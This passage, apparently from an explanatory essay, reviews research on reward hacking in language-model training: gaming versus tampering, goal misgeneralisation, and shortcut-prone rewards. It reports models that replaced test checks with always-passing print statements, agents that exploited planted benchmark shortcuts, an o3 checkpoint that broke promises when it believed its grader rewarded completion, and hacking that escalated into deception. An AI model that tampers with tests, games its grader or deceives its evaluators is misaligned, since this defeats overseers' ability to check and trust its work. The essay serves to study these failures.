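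When the labels are sound, the reward model's error closely resembles goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy trained on a correct reward learns a goal that coincides with the intended one during training. In a well-known example, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right of the level instead. A reward model that learns to favour length from sound labels has made the same kind of mistake. The difference is that the coin agent's reward was correct, whereas in RLHF the reward model itself has learned the wrong rule, and the policy may learn exactly what that model favours.

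The two errors can also combine, as they did when ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. Fixing the reward alone would not have removed the habit, because the policy had already generalised it.

It can be hard to blame reward hacking on the designer of the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems met an objective in unintended ways, says that experienced developers expect most reward functions to have loopholes, and recommends distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing. Responsibility is even harder to assign when the reward is learned. The labellers may have judged well and the training code may be correct, but the people who chose the response pairs may have included too few in which the better response depended on the request.

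### Gaming, tampering and wrong goals

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking into gaming and tampering. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a reward function that gives high reward to undesired behaviour, such as padding an answer. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, for example by changing the reward model's code or the memory that holds its output. The paper's example of tampering is the video game Super Mario World, which lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write code that raises its score.

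Gaming and tampering need different remedies. A better reward model would in principle solve any gaming problem, but it would not help against an agent that can overwrite the score. Protection against tampering depends on securing the software, hardware and feedback. Skalse and colleagues consider the boundary between the two imprecise, because a reward function that accounts for the effects of tampering could penalise it too. They treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking.

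The table sets the exploited shortcut beside its neighbours.

| Failure | Where the error lies | Must the policy represent its grader? | Does the output show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a response-only bonus | In the reward model | No | Usually, though a repeated opening shows only across many responses |
| Gaming tests in coding | In tests that check too little | No, but it may | Yes, to someone who reads the code or runs new tests |
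| Tampering with the reward | In the protection of the scoring process | No, but it may | In the record of the agent's actions, and perhaps not in its answer |
| Goal misgeneralisation | In what the policy learned | No | Only where the learned and intended goals come apart |

In all four, something that correlated with success in training stops correlating with it. Another of Laidlaw and colleagues' settings, a traffic simulator, is a clear example. Under normal human driving, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys. A policy that controlled some of the cars and optimised average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block on-ramps, so the correlation held until a policy optimised for speed. Goal misgeneralisation differs slightly, because a change in environment can break the correlation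 without any further optimisation.

Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking into four levels by what the policy exploits: surface features, shortcuts in reasoning, the weaknesses of a particular evaluator, and the environment in which the evaluation runs. They put verbosity, formatting, and sycophancy on the level of surface features, and test rewriting on the level of the environment. Grouping sycophancy with verbosity is misleading here, because a reward for agreeing with the user depends on the prompt and the two faults need different remedies.

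### Do checkable rewards remove the problem?

A program that compares an answer with a known solution necessarily uses the prompt. The answer 42 gets a point only on problems whose solution is 42, and bold type never gets one. Replacing a learned reward model with such a check therefore removes most of the reward for style. But Wang and colleagues warn that checkable rewards are narrow. If the program checks only the final answer, a valid derivation gets no more reward than a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

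The reward for a checkable task can still be partly prompt-free. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models on programming problems with a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and a further 3 for passing every test. The 0.5 is prompt-free because any program that compiles earns it, whatever the problem was. Bonuses for using a required format work the same way. Such rewards do little harm if correct answers earn much more, but they are the only rewards the policy can get on problems it can't solve.

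An unbalanced dataset can also reward a policy for giving the same answer to every question. If C is correct in 40% of multiple-choice questions, a policy that always answers C will be right 40% of the time. Here the policy ignores the prompt, while the reward depends on the prompt and is correct for every question.

Wu and Tang also let their models edit the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested it. During the first 10 or so training steps, the models rewrote the tests in many attempts. Most of these attempts failed because the new tests still had specific requirements that the model's own program did not meet. The models then went back to solving the problems. After about 25 steps, they returned to rewriting tests, but now they replaced the checks with print statements that always passed. The pattern appeared in both models with all five random seeds.

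The second way of cheating is more like a response-only shortcut than the first is. A test that requires a particular output passes only some programs, but a print statement passes any program for any problem, so the reward no longer depends on the prompt. The models had to tamper with the tests to bring this about, whereas with a faulty reward model, the reward doesn't depend on the prompt from the start.

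The models also cheated because they rarely earned reward honestly. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, the models returned to cheating sooner. With easier problems, one of the two models never returned to it. Similarly, a policy turns to style once most of its responses are equally good. In both cases, honest work accounts for little of the difference in reward between responses, because either too few responses are right or nearly all of them are.

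Wu and Tang chose this set-up as a stress test and acknowledge that developers can more simply deny a model access to its tests. Restricting access doesn't help when no program can check the answer and a language model does the grading. The grader then has weaknesses of its own, as GPT-4o did when it accepted wrong answers with headers and bullets. Model-based graders have even accepted near-empty or constant replies. A grader that keeps accepting the same reply to many different questions is ignoring the prompt, because no single reply can be right for all of them.

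### Shortcuts that agents recognise

A program can also compute a score correctly and still fail to measure what its developer wants. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven AI agents data-prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the score on a public test set but failed on a hidden one. In one task, each row of data came from an entity such as a user or device, and the target was

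y = (part predictable from the features) + (offset for the entity) + noise.

The features contained no information about an entity's offset. But the same entities appeared in the training data and the public test set, so an agent could estimate each offset by averaging that entity's training targets. This was impossible on the hidden set, which contained only new entities. In another task, the training data contained planted near-copies of test rows, and in the last, the labels were random, so nobody could predict them.

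Language-model judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for the task with shared entities, 72.5% for the one with near-copies and 16.3% for the one with random labels. In the runs classified as hacking on the first two tasks, the median prediction error was about 1.0 higher on the hidden set than on the public set. In the other runs on those tasks, the difference was 0.01.

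In half of the runs, the instructions asked the agent to optimise the public score without mentioning that its method had to be valid. An agent that used the shared entities in these runs may have been following its instructions literally. In the other half, the instructions warned against exactly such shortcuts, so this excuse doesn't apply. The rate of shortcut use was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. Only GPT-5.4 improved greatly, from 62.2% to 37.8%.

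The offset for an entity is much like a spurious feature in preference data, but these agents found it while working on a task, without needing thousands of updates. Six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned their own method in most of the runs that the judges agreed were hacking. Nothing comparable happens in best-of-n sampling from a model that has never seen the reward.

### When the policy models its grader

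An agent that recognises a shortcut has not necessarily learned to care about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A policy that opens its replies with "Okay" because training reinforced that word is not reward-seeking in this sense, since it would continue even if it came to believe that its grader disliked the word.

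To run the experiment that this definition suggests, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise. They used an early and a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

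| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The beliefs mattered far more late in training. The absolute rates are harder to interpret, because both sets of documents made honesty more prominent and probably discouraged both copies from breaking promises.

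Højmark and colleagues ran similar tests with response-only features of coding style, such as double quotes or a preference for one kind of loop. Over the course of the run, the model increasingly chose the style it believed its grader rewarded. In a transcript the researchers selected as an illustration, a user asked for an odd number, but the model ignored the request because it had seen that its grader rewarded even ones. That output alone would not distinguish this model from a policy trained on a reward model with a bonus for even numbers, but changing the model's beliefs about the grader would.

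The result may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but did not find the effect. This doesn't refute the measurements on o3, which was trained differently, but it is evidence that such training doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

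### Why varied training might favour general strategies

*Physics of RL*, an essay, uses a mathematical toy model to suggest why reward-seeking might spread. In each training episode, the AI either reasons about the reward or relies on a task-specific skill. Whichever approach gets more reward becomes more common, and each improves with use. Progress in one environment partly carries over to the others. If reasoning about the reward starts with an advantage and carries over at least as well as the task-specific skills, adding environments can make it dominate even if it is very rare at first. More environments are needed when it starts out rarer.

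The essay offers this as a hypothesis and reports no training experiment. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test the hypothesis.

The toy model's argument applies by analogy to a response-only feature, which earns its bonus across prompts. Suppose an update on one kind of prompt carries over to every other kind at a tenth of its strength. With 100 kinds of prompt, a habit that earns the same bonus on all of them is reinforced 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as strongly on each kind as a skill that is useful only on that kind.

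The comparison with reward-seeking is only an analogy, because a strategy can be general without involving the grader. One reader of *Physics of RL* noted that arithmetic also generalises well and isn't reward-seeking. A fixed habit and reward-seeking also respond differently to a change of grader. If a new reward model penalises length, a habit of padding loses reward and training will weaken it, while a reward-seeking policy that notices the change will shorten its answers and keep its high score. A response-only shortcut is also fixed, so pairs in which the request reverses the right choice can expose it. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding more varied training cases may not remove reward-seeking, since a policy that correctly anticipates its grader scores well on all of them.

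### Does exploiting length or format lead to worse behaviour?

There is evidence that some kinds of reward hacking lead to broader misbehaviour. According to Wu and Tang, *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) found that hacking strategies can generalise to new prompts and new forms of evaluation. They also report that Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) found that hacking can escalate into deceptive behaviour that persists after training. Højmark and colleagues found that changing beliefs about the grader shifted the behaviour of the open model gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points on average. The shift was 86 points in versions that others had trained to cheat on tests.

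Wang and colleagues extend the argument to surface features. They propose that rewarding traits such as verbosity teaches a policy that producing what the evaluator can observe earns more reward than doing the task, and that this can develop into deliberate manipulation of the evaluator. This account of how length exploitation develops is a hypothesis. The experiments with o3, gpt-oss-120b and the two coding models do not show that exploiting length or format alone leads to broader misbehaviour, because none of them involved training a model with a bonus for length or format and then looking for other effects.

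There are reasons to expect a weaker effect, if there is one. Replacing a test with a print statement plainly defeats the purpose of the test, whereas many users want longer answers, and nothing in the prompt marks them as cheating. This difference may matter, because Højmark and colleagues report that inoculation prompting can partly prevent reward hacking from spreading to other misbehaviour. The method narrows the gap between the behaviour that developers say they want and the behaviour that training rewards. With length, that gap may already be small. Flattery and false confidence can mislead the user, so evidence about length should not be assumed to apply to them.

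One way to investigate is to use a direction that Wu and Tang found in the models' internal states, which corresponds to taking illegitimate shortcuts. They extracted it from pairs of sentences unrelated to coding. In 97% of comparisons, an attempt that rewrote the tests scored higher on this direction than one that did not. For directions corresponding to verbosity, formality and code style, the figure was 51% to 57%, close to chance. Verbosity therefore does not distinguish test rewriting, but these results do not show whether a policy that pads its answers also moves along the shortcut direction.

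A direct test would compare two policies that write equally long answers. One would learn to do so from a length bonus that its prompts never mention, and the other from prompts that ask for long answers. If only the first became more sensitive to its grader's preferences, or more willing to cheat on tests, the cause would be the unannounced bonus and not the length itself. If neither changed, developers could treat padding as a quality problem and test for wider misbehaviour only in models that have learned to cheat.
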